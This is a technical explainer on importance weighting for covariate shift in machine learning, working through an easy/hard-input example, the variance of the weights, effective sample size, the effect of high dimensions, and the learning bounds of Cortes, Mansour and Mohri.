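# Importance weighting under covariate shift and the limits set by its variance

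## What is covariate shift, and how does reweighting training examples correct for it?

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs used to train a predictive model are distributed differently from the inputs it receives in use, but the relation between each input and its correct output stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable.) The standard correction is importance weighting, which weights each training example in proportion to how much more common its input is in use than in training, so that the weighted training data represent the data the model will be used on. The correction is exact on average over all the training sets that could have been drawn, but the estimate from a single training set can be far from the truth, especially when some of the weights are large. Much of the theory of importance weighting concerns the size of this error.

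Mismatches between training and test conditions are common. In the preface to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) give the example of an email filter that took a few years to develop, by which time the types of spam may have changed. They trace such problems to causes ranging from biased experimental design to test conditions that can't be reproduced during training. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) lists robot control, bioinformatics, brain–computer interfaces and econometrics as fields where covariate shift is likely.

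### Risk, and what training minimises

In supervised learning, a predictor h guesses the label y of an input x, and a loss function scores each guess. The simplest loss for classification is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The risk of h is its expected loss over some distribution of inputs and labels, so with this loss the risk is the error rate.

The distribution is unknown, so training uses the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n training examples. Empirical risk minimisation chooses the predictor with the lowest empirical risk from a class of candidates. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the usual justification, which is that the empirical risk of a given predictor is an unbiased estimate of its true risk. Each example's loss has the true risk as its expected value, so the average does too.

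That argument assumes that the training examples come from the distribution on which the predictor will be used. Suppose instead that the training inputs come from a source distribution Q, with density q(x), and the inputs met in deployment come from a target distribution P, with density p(x). (For discrete inputs, "density" means "share".) The user cares about the target risk R(h), the expected loss on inputs from P. The ordinary empirical risk estimates the expected loss on inputs from Q, which can be very different.

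Source and target risk can differ widely. Suppose every input is either easy or hard, and easy inputs make up 90% of the source but only 50% of the target. If a predictor errs on 2% of easy inputs and 30% of hard ones, its source risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, and its target risk is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%. A developer who measured the error rate on held-out source data would expect about 4.8% on the target too, and collecting more source data would not correct the estimate.

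### What changes and what stays fixed

Covariate shift holds when p and q differ but the distribution of the label given the input is the same under P and Q. In the example, hard inputs become five times as common, but the right answer to each input does not change. The error rates of 2% and 30% therefore carry over from source to target, and only the mix of inputs differs. We can thus estimate the target risk from the source data by correcting the proportions.

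Two other kinds of shift break this condition. In label shift, also called target shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label does not, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms remain the same. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) points out that the correcting ratio then depends only on the label. If the labelling rule changes, for example because users who once welcomed a newsletter now consider it spam, reweighting inputs will not help, because the old labels are wrong for the new use. The spam filter is therefore a case of covariate shift only to the extent that senders have changed what they write and recipients have not changed what they consider spam.

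### The reweighting identity

The importance weight of an input is the density ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x). Easy inputs in the example have weight 0.5/0.9 = 5/9, and hard inputs have weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. Multiplying each training loss by its weight turns an average over the source into an average over the target. To see why, write L(x) for the expected loss of h at input x, allowing for any randomness in the label. Then:

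1. The source average of w times the loss = Σ q(x) · w(x) · L(x)
2. = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · L(x)
3. = Σ p(x) · L(x)
4. = R(h)

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums. Line 2 writes out the weight. Line 3 cancels q(x), which is valid only if the support of P, the set of inputs on which P puts probability, lies inside the support of Q. Line 4 relies on covariate shift. L(x) comes from source labels, and it equals the expected loss on target labels only because the labels follow the same rule in the source and the target.

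If the support condition fails, the sum in line 1 omits the inputs that the source never produces. If the source contained no hard inputs, every training example would be easy and have weight 0.5, so the weighted average would be 1%. It would miss the 15 percentage points that hard inputs contribute to the target risk, and this error would be undetectable from the training losses. Sugiyama and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the training density is positive everywhere in the input domain, which is sufficient but slightly stronger than the identity requires.

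With hard inputs present in the source, the arithmetic comes out right:

| | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Error rate | Part of source risk | Part of weighted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 50% | 5/9 | 2% | 1.8% | 1% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 5 | 30% | 3% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 4.8% | 16% |

Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, states more generally that the source average of w times g equals the target average of g for any function g of the input. Setting g to 1 gives a useful check, since the weights must then average exactly 1 under the source. In this example, 0.9 × 5/9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1. Shalizi also notes that w is known in measure theory as the Radon–Nikodym derivative of P with respect to Q, the general tool for converting integrals under one distribution into integrals under another.

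### From the identity to a training method

The identity concerns averages over the whole source distribution. Its counterpart for a finite sample is the weighted empirical risk,

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n training examples. Take 1,000 source examples in exactly the expected proportions. Of 900 easy ones the predictor gets 18 wrong, and of 100 hard ones it gets 30 wrong. Unweighted, that is 48 errors in 1,000. Weighted, the 18 easy errors count as 10 and the 30 hard errors as 150, which makes 160 in 1,000, or 16%. Real samples will not match the proportions so neatly, but by the law of large numbers the weighted average converges on the target risk as n grows, even though every example came from the source.

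Importance-weighted empirical risk minimisation chooses the predictor with the lowest weighted empirical risk. Weighted and unweighted risk can rank predictors differently. Suppose a rival predictor errs on 6% of inputs of either kind. Ordinary training on a large sample would discard it because the original predictor has a lower source risk, 4.8%. Weighted training would keep it because the original predictor's target risk is 16%. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) states that under covariate shift the plain empirical risk is a biased estimate of target risk, that its minimiser may do badly on the target, and that weighting removes the bias.

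The same weights can also be used to choose between models after training. Ordinary cross-validation trains on part of the source data and tests on the rest, so it estimates the risk on the source distribution, not the target. The weighted version multiplies each held-out loss by the weight of its input. Kimura and Hino derive it step by step. Its estimate of the target risk is almost unbiased, with a slight bias because, as in ordinary cross-validation, each round trains on slightly fewer examples than the final model will use.

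### What the method needs, and what unbiasedness leaves open

Weighting requires labelled examples from the source and the value of the ratio w at each one. It requires no labels from the target, which is most of its practical appeal, since unlabelled inputs from deployment are often plentiful when labels are slow or expensive to get. The ratio is sometimes known in advance because the people who collected the data chose the sampling rates, but more often it has to be estimated. Sugiyama and colleagues estimate it from training and test inputs, leaving out the training labels as irrelevant to the ratio. Shalizi warns that this is as hard as estimating a probability density, which is very hard in high dimensions. Errors in the ratio carry over into the weighted risk, which is guaranteed to be unbiased only with the true weights.

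Even with the true weights, the estimate is unbiased only in the sense that its average over many hypothetical samples is correct. Suppose each sample contains 20 source examples from the easy/hard problem. One mistake on a hard input adds 5/20, or 25 percentage points, to the weighted estimate, while one mistake on an easy input adds about 3. In 54% of such samples, the predictor makes no mistake on a hard input, and the estimate averages about 1%. In the other 46%, the estimate is at least 25%. The average over all samples is 16%, as the identity guarantees, but almost no individual sample gives an estimate near 16%. The developer has only one sample and is more likely than not to see an estimate that is far too low.

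*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that standard weighting can be unstable in finite samples despite its theoretical appeal. Kimura and Hino cite 2016 experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted estimates were consistently lower than the true error. How unstable the weighting is depends on the variance of the weights.

The weighted empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the test risk for a predictor fixed before anyone looks at the sample. But training selects a predictor because its weighted empirical risk on that sample is low, so the estimate tends to understate the selected predictor's test risk. Unweighted training has the same problem, and the usual remedy of evaluating on a fresh held-out set also works here, as long as the held-out losses are weighted too.

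### Origins in surveys and simulation

Reweighting is older than machine learning. Statisticians reached it by two routes, one of which was survey sampling. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (De Waal and Scholtus, 2023) credits Hansen and Hurwitz (1943), for samples drawn with replacement, and Horvitz and Thompson (1952) with showing that a survey can include different people or firms with different probabilities and still yield unbiased estimates, if each unit is weighted in inverse proportion to its probability of inclusion. The probabilities must be known, and none may be zero, which is the support condition in another form.

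Suppose the population in the easy/hard example is half easy and half hard, and easy cases enter the training set with probability 0.9 and hard cases with probability 0.1. Overall, half the population is included. Dividing this overall probability of 0.5 by the probability for each kind gives weights of 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for easy cases and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for hard cases, the same as before. Kimura and Hino give this formula for sample selection bias, with the condition that selection may depend on the input but not on the label once the input is fixed.

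The other route was Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random sampling to estimate quantities too hard to calculate. Barton, Nakayama and Schruben (2017), in *History of Improving Statistical Efficiency*, place the early advances in Herman Kahn's work between 1948 and 1952, including a 1949 paper with Harris, and note that Air Force contracts supported much of the related research at RAND. Kahn and Mann (1957), in the RAND paper *Monte Carlo*, use dice to explain the technique, which became known as importance sampling. The chance of throwing a total of three with two fair dice is 1/18, so most throws in a simulation are wasted. If the dice are loaded so that a one and a two each come up with probability 1/3 instead of 1/6, a total of three becomes four times as likely. Counting each total of three as 1/4 corrects for the loading, and for the same number of throws the percentage error falls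 by slightly more than half.

In a simulation, the analyst chooses the sampling distribution to make the estimate more precise. Under covariate shift, the source distribution was usually chosen for other reasons or not chosen at all, and the weights have to make up for that. Kahn and Mann warned that a sampling distribution designed for one estimate can work badly for another. For example, a simulation of nuclear particles designed to estimate how many penetrate a shield will be very poor at estimating how many bounce back.

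Hidetoshi Shimodaira brought the two traditions together in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which *Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area estimation* credits with the first use of the term "covariate shift". The work had begun earlier, since the *LSIC Home Page*, which distributes software for the method, dates its first version to December 1997. Shimodaira started from maximum likelihood, which fits a statistical model by choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Maximum likelihood adds up one log-likelihood term per observation, and Shimodaira multiplied each term by a weight. If the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true relation, the best weight in large samples is the density ratio p(x)/q(x), whereas equal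 weights are best if the model is correct. For samples of moderate size, the best choice lay between the two, and Shimodaira derived a criterion for picking it from the data.

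## How much does weighting increase the variance of an estimate?

For a predictor chosen in advance, the weighted empirical risk is an average of n independent terms, each a weight times a loss, so its variance is the variance of one term under the source, divided by n. With 1,000 source examples from the easy/hard problem, the weighted estimate of the original predictor's 16% target risk has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. An ordinary average over 1,000 labelled target examples would have a standard error of 1.2 points. The weighted estimate therefore has 5.4 times the variance, and the 1,000 source examples give about as precise an estimate as 184 labelled target examples.

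That figure depends on the predictor, and computing it requires the error rate on each kind of input. Most of the theory uses the second moment of the weights instead, which is simpler and depends only on P and Q.

### The second moment of the weights

The second moment, written d2(P||Q) or d2 for short, is the average of w² under the source. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, derive the variance of the weights from it, using the fact that the weights average 1 under the source:

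1. Source average of w² = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)]² = Σ p(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] = d2
2. Variance of w = (average of w²) − (average of w)² = d2 − 1

Line 1 also shows that d2 is the average of w over target inputs. In the easy/hard example, half the target inputs have weight 5/9 and half have weight 5, so d2 = 2.78 and the variance of w over source inputs is 1.78. Averaging w² over source inputs gives the same d2, 0.9 × (5/9)² + 0.1 × 5² = 0.28 + 2.5, and nine-tenths of it comes from the hard inputs, which are a tenth of the source.

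If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average of (w × loss)² cannot exceed d2, so the variance of the weighted risk is at most d2/n. This bound holds for every predictor, but it can be loose for a good one, whose losses are mostly zero. For the original predictor, the variance is 0.73/n and the bound is 2.78/n.

### Rényi divergence

The second moment belongs to a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another. For any positive order α other than 1, the Rényi divergence of P from Q is

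D_α(P||Q) = [1/(α − 1)] · ln Σ p(x)^α · q(x)^(1−α),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. The orders 1 and infinity follow as limits, as van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, explain. The sum in the formula equals the target average of w^(α−1). The exponential of the divergence is therefore a kind of average of the weights over target inputs, and large weights have more influence on it at higher orders.

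| Order | Exponential of the divergence | Value in the easy/hard example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geometric mean of w over the target | 1.67 |
| 2 | Ordinary mean of w over the target, which is d2 | 2.78 |
| Infinity | Largest weight | 5 |

The divergence of order 1 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the target average of ln w, which is 0.51 here. The divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence, Σ (p(x) − q(x))²/q(x). Because p = wq, this sum is the source average of (w − 1)², which is the variance of the weights.

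Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. Two distributions can therefore have a modest KL divergence and a very large d2, and the gap between these two values affects how many examples weighting needs.

The direction of the shift matters too. If the source were half hard and the target only 10% hard, the weights would be 1.8 for easy inputs and 0.2 for hard ones, and d2 would be 1.64 instead of 2.78. Weighting increases the variance less when the source has too many examples of one kind of input than when it has too few. If the source lacks some inputs that the target contains, every divergence of order above 1 is infinite.

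### From the second moment to an effective sample size

Practitioners usually report the effect of weighting on precision as an effective sample size (ESS), the number of target examples that would give about the same precision as the n weighted ones. The standard ESS formula comes from a variant of weighting with self-normalised weights, where each weight is divided by the sum of the weights in the sample. The estimate of target risk is then Σ w(xᵢ) · lossᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ).

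Self-normalisation cancels any constant factor in the weights, so we only need to know the density ratio up to a constant. It also prevents any single weight from exceeding 1. However, it makes the estimate biased, as Cortes and colleagues point out. The bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias matters mainly in small samples. Self-normalisation can raise or lower the variance. In the easy/hard example with n = 1,000, it lowers the standard error from 2.7 points to 2.4, because a sample with too many hard inputs also has too large a sum of weights, and dividing by that sum offsets part of the error.

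In the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, Ting (2026) derives the ESS with the delta method, which approximates the variance of a function of averages by treating the function as a straight line near its expected value. Write f for the loss, I for its target average, A for the sample average of w × f and B for the sample average of w. The self-normalised estimate is A/B. With weights that average 1 under the source, the argument runs as follows:

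1. A has expected value I, and B has expected value 1. When both are close to these values, A/B − I ≈ A − I·B.
2. The right-hand side is the sample average of w × (f − I), which has expected value zero. Its variance is 1/n times the source average of w² × (f − I)².
3. A source average of w² times anything is a target average of w times the same thing, so the variance is 1/n times the target average of w × (f − I)².
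4. If w and (f − I)² are uncorrelated over the target, the average of their product is the product of their averages. The first average is d2 and the second is the variance of f under P, so the variance of the estimate is about d2 · Var_P(f)/n.
5. An ordinary average over m target examples has variance Var_P(f)/m. The two are equal when m = n/d2.
6. Replacing the source averages of w and w² with sample averages gives the usual formula, ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

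If 1,000 source examples fall in exactly the expected proportions, the weights sum to 1,000 and the squared weights sum to 2,778, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 360, or 36% of n.

*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) proves that ESS/n converges to 1/d2 as n grows, if d2 is finite. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the ESS formula by n² shows that ESS/n is the squared sample average of w divided by the sample average of w². By the law of large numbers, the numerator of this ratio converges to 1 and the denominator to d2. In the easy/hard example, 1/d2 is exactly 0.36.

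### How good the approximation is

Step 4 is the weakest part of the derivation. It holds for the rival predictor, which errs on 6% of both easy and hard inputs, because its squared deviations are equally large on both. For that predictor, 1,000 source examples are worth about 360. The original predictor makes most of its mistakes on hard inputs, which also have the large weights. Stopping at step 3 shows that its 1,000 examples are worth about 230, so the formula overstates their worth by more than half.

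The formula is used more widely than its justification supports. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace it to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong and estimate that thousands of publications use it. They could find no published article with the last step of the derivation, only a blog post by Robert. The derivation drops a remainder, and Kong and two co-authors wrote in 1994 that nothing guaranteed it was small. Elvira and colleagues compared the formula with the true ratio of variances for estimates of the mean of a standard normal target, using samples of 4, 16 and 256 points from a normal source with the same spread and a mean up to three standard deviations away. The formula overstated the true ratio in every case, by more as the means moved apart. When they varied the spread of the source instead, the formula was sometimes too high and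 sometimes too low.

The formula has other faults because it depends only on the weights in the sample. It always gives a number between 1 and n, even when the true variance is infinite, and it gives n whenever all the weights are equal. About 12% of samples of 20 from the easy/hard problem contain no hard inputs. Every example then has the same weight, so the formula gives an ESS of 20 even though the sample has no information about half of the target. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, warn of a similar case in which all the points fall in a flat tail of the target.

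They also place the formula in a family with a parameter β, which matches the order of the Rényi divergence. For the 1,000 examples above, dividing n by the three values in the table gives 600 for β = 1, 360 for the usual β = 2, and 200 for infinite β. In simulations of two scenarios, Martino and Elvira found that values of β above 2 came closer to the true ratio of variances, which is consistent with the usual formula tending to overestimate the effective sample size.

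The second moment, d2, has a firmer theoretical basis than the ESS formula. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) reviews a bound that needs none of the approximations above. For any function with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate is at most 4·d2/n. The ESS is best treated as a rough estimate of n/d2, which is itself a rough guide to the precision for any particular predictor. A low ESS is a useful warning that the estimate may be imprecise, but a high ESS is only weak evidence that it is precise.

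### Shifts between normal distributions

Normal (Gaussian) distributions show how quickly d2 can grow, because the calculation has an exact answer. Suppose that the source is a standard normal distribution and the target is the same distribution moved by λ standard deviations. The weight is w(x) = exp(λx − λ²/2), and its average over the target is exp(λ²). If d independent coordinates all move by λ, the weight is a product of d such factors, so

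d2 = exp(d · λ²).

A shift of one standard deviation is mild in a single coordinate, where the two distributions overlap heavily. Its cost multiplies with each further coordinate:

| Coordinates shifted by one standard deviation | d2 | Worth of a million source examples (n/d2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 368,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 135,000 |
| 5 | 148 | 6,700 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 45 |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 0.8 |

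The increase in variance depends only on d · λ², so a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 1,000 coordinates increases the variance as much as a shift of a full standard deviation in each of ten. A developer who checked the features one at a time would hardly notice the smaller shifts.

In the ten-coordinate case, the median weight is exp(−5), or 0.007, although the mean is 1. Fewer than one source example in a thousand has a weight above 148, yet on average these examples supply half of the total weight. Half of the second moment comes from weights above three million, which occur in fewer than one source example in a billion. An ESS computed from a real sample of a million would usually be well above 45, because the sample would be missing the weights that contribute most to the variance.

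Cortes and colleagues note that when the shift is large enough relative to the sample size, all the weights in the sample are likely to be close to zero. The ordinary weighted estimate then assigns a probability near zero to both an event and its complement. Self-normalisation fixes this inconsistency by making the weights add up to one, but the largest weight is then likely to exceed all the others combined, so the estimate depends mostly on a single example.

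A difference in spread can be worse than a difference in means. If the two means are equal and the standard deviations are s_Q for the source and s_P for the target, the general formula given by van Erven and Harremoës reduces to

d2 = s_Q² / [s_P · √(2·s_Q² − s_P²)].

This is finite only if s_Q is more than 1/√2 (about 0.71) times s_P. When the source is narrower than the target, the weights grow towards the tails, and below that threshold their squares grow faster than the source density falls. With s_P = 1, d2 is 1.6 for a source standard deviation of 0.75, 5.6 for 0.71, and infinite for 0.70. A source that is too wide increases d2 far less, to only 7.1 even at ten times the target's standard deviation.

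Cortes and colleagues ran a small classification experiment on each side of the threshold. The source and target were both mixtures of two normal distributions in the plane, and the classifier had to separate points inside a circle from points outside it using a line tangent to the circle. When the source standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, weighted training converged fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error still averaged close to 50% over 40 runs, even with 5,000 training points, and varied widely from run to run.

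They also work through a case in which both distributions are centred on zero, with a source standard deviation of 1 and a target standard deviation of 10. The support condition holds, but 69% of the target lies more than four units from the centre, where a million source examples include only about 63. A source point at the centre has a weight of 0.1, one at a distance of 4 has a weight of about 275, and one at a distance of 5 has a weight of about 24,000. The most extreme of n source points lies roughly √(2 ln n) from the centre, which gives it a weight of order n^0.99. The n weights sum to n on average, so the largest weight grows almost as fast as the total, and collecting more data does little to reduce its share. A few extreme points therefore have a large influence on which predictor the training selects.

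### Why extra features never help

The multiplication across coordinates reflects a general rule, proved by Maia Polo and Vicente, that adding features to the input never lowers d2. Suppose the input is split into original features x₁ and added features x₂. The weight of the pair is the weight of x₁ times the weight of x₂ given x₁. For any fixed x₁, the average of the second factor under the target distribution equals its second moment under the source distribution, which is one plus its variance and so at least 1. Averaging over x₁ then gives a d2 for the pair at least as large as the d2 for x₁ alone.

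An added feature raises the variance even if it has no bearing on the label, because the proof does not depend on the label. Suppose that each input in the easy/hard problem also has a time stamp, and that arrival time is independent of difficulty and the label. If 90% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs arrived in the daytime, weights computed from both features have a d2 of 2.78² = 7.7, and the ESS falls from 36% of n to 13%. Weights based on difficulty alone would correct the risk just as well. Adding a feature leaves d2 unchanged only if the feature's distribution, given the other features, is the same in the source and the target.

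Maia Polo and Vicente simulated the effect with the shifted normal distributions described above. The label was 100 times the first coordinate plus a little noise, so the other coordinates were irrelevant. For each size of shift and number of coordinates, they drew 50 training sets and 50 test sets of a million points each, and trained decision trees with the true weights. Decision trees repeatedly split the data on one feature at a time, and they work well even when some features are irrelevant. The average test error still rose as the number of coordinates grew. The task and the amount of data stayed the same, so the likely cause is the smaller ESS.

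They also compared weighted with unweighted training on ten real datasets. They added random noise features to most of the datasets to bring the total to 32, split each dataset so that the ESS was below 1% of n, and kept the splits in which the shift most harmed a tree trained on the source. Even so, weighting by the true ratio gave a higher average error than no weighting on nine of the ten regression tasks and all ten classification tasks. The increase on the regression tasks ranged from 1% to 124%. Estimated weights did slightly better than the true ones on almost every task, so errors in the weights cannot explain the poor results.

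The number of features alone is a poor measure of the problem, since only features that shift raise d2. Similarly, Sanz-Alonso and Wang note that Bayesian models with millions of parameters often have a much lower effective dimension. When many coordinates do differ, they describe a "weight collapse", in which the largest self-normalised weight approaches 1 unless the sample grows exponentially with the dimension. Wang and Rudin (2017), in *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift*, found that discarding features before weighting helps only sometimes, because it introduces a bias of its own.

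## What do the learning bounds guarantee?

The variance calculation applies to a predictor chosen in advance, but training picks one for its low weighted empirical risk on the sample. A learning bound accounts for this by guaranteeing that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every predictor in the class has a target risk no higher than its weighted empirical risk plus a given margin. The developer sets δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Cortes and colleagues proved a series of such bounds in 2010, assuming exact weights and a loss between 0 and 1.

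### Weights with a known maximum

Suppose that no weight exceeds M, so that each term w × loss lies between 0 and M. Hoeffding's inequality is a general result about averages of independent terms confined to an interval. For a fixed predictor, it limits the chance that the weighted empirical risk misses R(h) by more than ε to 2·exp(−2nε²/M²). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin

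M · √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

This is M times the margin for n labelled target examples, so weighting appears to need M² times as much data. In the easy/hard example M is 5, so 10,000 source examples give the same margin as 400 labelled target examples.

Hoeffding's inequality is far too pessimistic here because it uses only the size of the largest weight and ignores how rarely that weight occurs. It does worse than rejection sampling, which keeps each source example with probability w(x)/M and discards the rest, so that the remaining examples follow the target distribution. Cortes and colleagues consider rejection sampling wasteful because it keeps only one example in M on average, but it would still leave about 2,000 target examples out of 10,000.

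### Replacing the maximum with the second moment

Bernstein's inequality takes account of the variance of the terms as well as their range. To apply it, Cortes and colleagues first bound the source average of (w × loss)². As noted earlier, this average is at most d2, but they prove a more general lemma. For any α ≥ 1,

source average of (w × loss)² ≤ d_{α+1} · R(h)^(1 − 1/α),

where d_{α+1} is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order α + 1. With L for the loss, the proof for α > 1 runs as follows:

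1. Σ q·w²·L² = Σ p·w·L², because q·w = p.
2. Split each term into (p^(1/α) · w) × (p^(1−1/α) · L²). Hölder's inequality, which bounds a sum of products by a product of two sums of powers, gives at most (Σ p·w^α)^(1/α) × (Σ p·L^(2α/(α−1)))^(1−1/α).
3. The first factor is d_{α+1} by definition.
4. In the second factor, L lies between 0 and 1 and its exponent is above 1, so the power is no larger than L itself. The sum is therefore at most Σ p·L = R(h).

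At α = 1 the lemma reduces to the bound of d2. Higher values of α give large weights more influence but also let a low risk reduce the bound. For the original predictor in the easy/hard example, whose target risk is 16%, the lemma gives 2.78 at α = 1, 1.42 at α = 2, and 0.80 as α approaches infinity. The true value is 0.76. The drawback is that the unknown R(h) then appears on both sides of the final bound.

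The rest of the proof is short:

1. Let Z = w × loss − R(h). Its mean is zero, its absolute value is at most M, and its variance σ² is at most d2.
2. By Bernstein's inequality, the chance that R(h) exceeds the weighted empirical risk by more than ε is at most exp(−(nε²/2) / (σ² + Mε/3)).
3. Setting this equal to δ gives a quadratic equation in ε, with the solution ε = M·ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(M²·ln²(1/δ)/(9n²) + 2σ²·ln(1/δ)/n).
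4. The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots. Applying this and replacing σ² with d2 gives the margin 2M·ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2·d2·ln(1/δ)/n).

The largest weight now appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n. In large samples the other term is larger, and it depends on the shift only through d2.

### From one predictor to a class

A union bound extends the result to a finite class of predictors. If the bound for each of N predictors fails with probability at most δ/N, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. Using δ/N in place of δ changes ln(1/δ) in the formula to ln N + ln(1/δ), and the bound then holds for whichever predictor training selects. For infinite classes, Cortes and colleagues note that N can be replaced by a covering number, the number of predictors needed so that every member of the class is close to one of them.

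Take 1,000 candidate predictors, 10,000 source examples and δ = 0.05. The logarithms add up to 9.90. With d2 = 2.78 and M = 5, the first term of the margin is 0.0033 and the second is 0.0742:

| Inequality | Margin under the easy/hard shift | Margin without shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding (one-sided) | 0.111 | 0.022 |
| Bernstein with d2 | 0.0775 | 0.045 |

The Bernstein formula gives a margin of 4.5 percentage points without the shift and just under 8 with it. Bringing the margin back to 4.5 would take about 28,400 source examples, 2.8 times as many, which is close to the factor of d2 that the effective sample size suggests. This comparison makes weighting look somewhat better than it should, because the Bernstein formula is loose when there is no shift. It allows for a variance of up to 1, although a loss between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4. Hoeffding's inequality uses the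 correct limit of 1/4 and gives a margin of 2.2 points without the shift.

The bounds also limit how much worse the selected predictor can be than the best predictor in the class. The selected predictor has the lower weighted empirical risk, so the difference in their target risks is at most the margin for the whole class plus a margin for the best predictor alone. With δ split between the two margins, their sum here is 12.7 points. If the best predictor were the rival, with 6% target risk, the guarantee would allow training to select any predictor with target risk up to 18.7%, including the original at 16%. Training would almost never prefer the original to the rival, because their 10-point gap in target risk is many times the standard errors of the two estimates (0.9 and 0.4 points). The margin is a worst-case figure, and its dependence on n and d2 is more informative than its size.

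### Lower bounds

Cortes and colleagues also prove that no analysis of plain weighting can remove the dependence on d2. Suppose that the weights have a maximum M, that n is at least M²/(d2 − 1), and that the class contains a predictor with a loss of 1 on every input. Then, with probability at least 2/41², or about 0.0012, some predictor in the class has a weighted empirical risk that differs from its target risk by at least

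√((d2 − 1) / (4n)).

The always-wrong predictor explains the result. Its target risk is 1, and its weighted empirical risk is the average weight in the sample, which has a standard deviation of √((d2 − 1)/n). The bound is half that standard deviation. The easy/hard example meets the condition on n when n is at least 15, and at n = 10,000 the bound is 0.67 points. The result guarantees only a tiny probability of an error at least this large, but by the normal approximation an average misses its mean by at least half a standard deviation about 62% of the time.

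This lower bound limits how accurately the weighted risk can estimate the risk of all predictors at once. It does not imply that training will fail, since training is very unlikely to select a predictor that is always wrong. The bound also applies only to plain weights. Self-normalised weights sum to one, so with them the estimated risk of the always-wrong predictor is exactly 1 in every sample.

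A stronger result covers every possible estimator. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, study off-policy estimation, where data collected under one decision rule serve to evaluate another. They prove that for any δ below 1/4 and any estimator, there are distributions P and Q and a bounded function whose target average the estimator misses, with probability at least δ, by at least

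√(d2 · ln(1/δ) / (6n))

times the function's largest absolute value. The result requires d2 to be at least 3 and n to be at least ln(1/δ).

Their construction has only two inputs, A and B. A is rare enough in the source that a sample of size n contains none of it with probability 2δ. The function is zero at B and either positive or negative at A, with the same size in both cases. A sample without A gives no information about the sign, so for one of the two signs any estimate is off by at least the full size of the average, even if P and Q are known exactly. The leading term of the Bernstein margin therefore has the best possible dependence on d2, n and δ, up to a constant factor.

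### Weights without a maximum

The weights are unbounded under many ordinary shifts. Shalizi gives the example of two normal distributions with the same variance and means of 0 and 0.05. They are almost indistinguishable, and d2 is only 1.0025, but the weight grows without limit in the tail. M is therefore infinite, which makes both of the margins above useless.

For this case, Cortes and colleagues replace the maximum weight with the condition that d2 is finite. They measure the complexity of the class by its pseudo-dimension k. This is the size of the largest set of inputs at which one can fix a threshold for each input and find, for every possible pattern of "above" and "below", a predictor whose losses fit the pattern. If every weight is positive, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

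R(h) ≤ weighted empirical risk + 2^(5/4) · √d2 · [(k·ln(2en/k) + ln(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8).

The unusual power of 3/8 comes from the way the proof handles large values:

1. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the integral, over all thresholds t, of the probability that the quantity exceeds t. The sample average is the same integral with sample proportions in place of probabilities.
2. Whether w × loss exceeds t is a yes-or-no question, so a bound for binary outcomes applies even though w × loss has no maximum. Except with probability at most 4·G·exp(−nε²/4), every such probability exceeds its sample proportion by at most ε times the square root of the probability. This holds for all predictors and thresholds at once. G is the largest number of different ways the class can split 2n points, and it grows only polynomially in n when k is finite.
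3. Integrating these errors over t with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total error by √d2 · ε · √(2 − ln ε). The logarithm arises from the long range of thresholds between typical and extreme values.
4. To simplify the formula, the proof uses the inequality ε·√(1 − ½·ln ε) ≤ ε^(3/4). With u = 1/√ε, this is the familiar fact that 1 + ln u ≤ u.
5. Apart from logarithms, ε is of order n^(−1/2), so ε^(3/4) is of order n^(−3/8).

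The slower rate therefore comes from step 4, and Cortes and colleagues say that a more precise but less readable version converges faster. Weighting does not change the pseudo-dimension because the weights are assumed to be positive, so w × loss exceeds a threshold r exactly when the loss exceeds r/w.

The constants are large. With k = 10, d2 = 2.78 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.68 for 10,000 examples and 0.14 for a million. Halving the margin takes more than six times as many examples, compared with four times at the usual rate.

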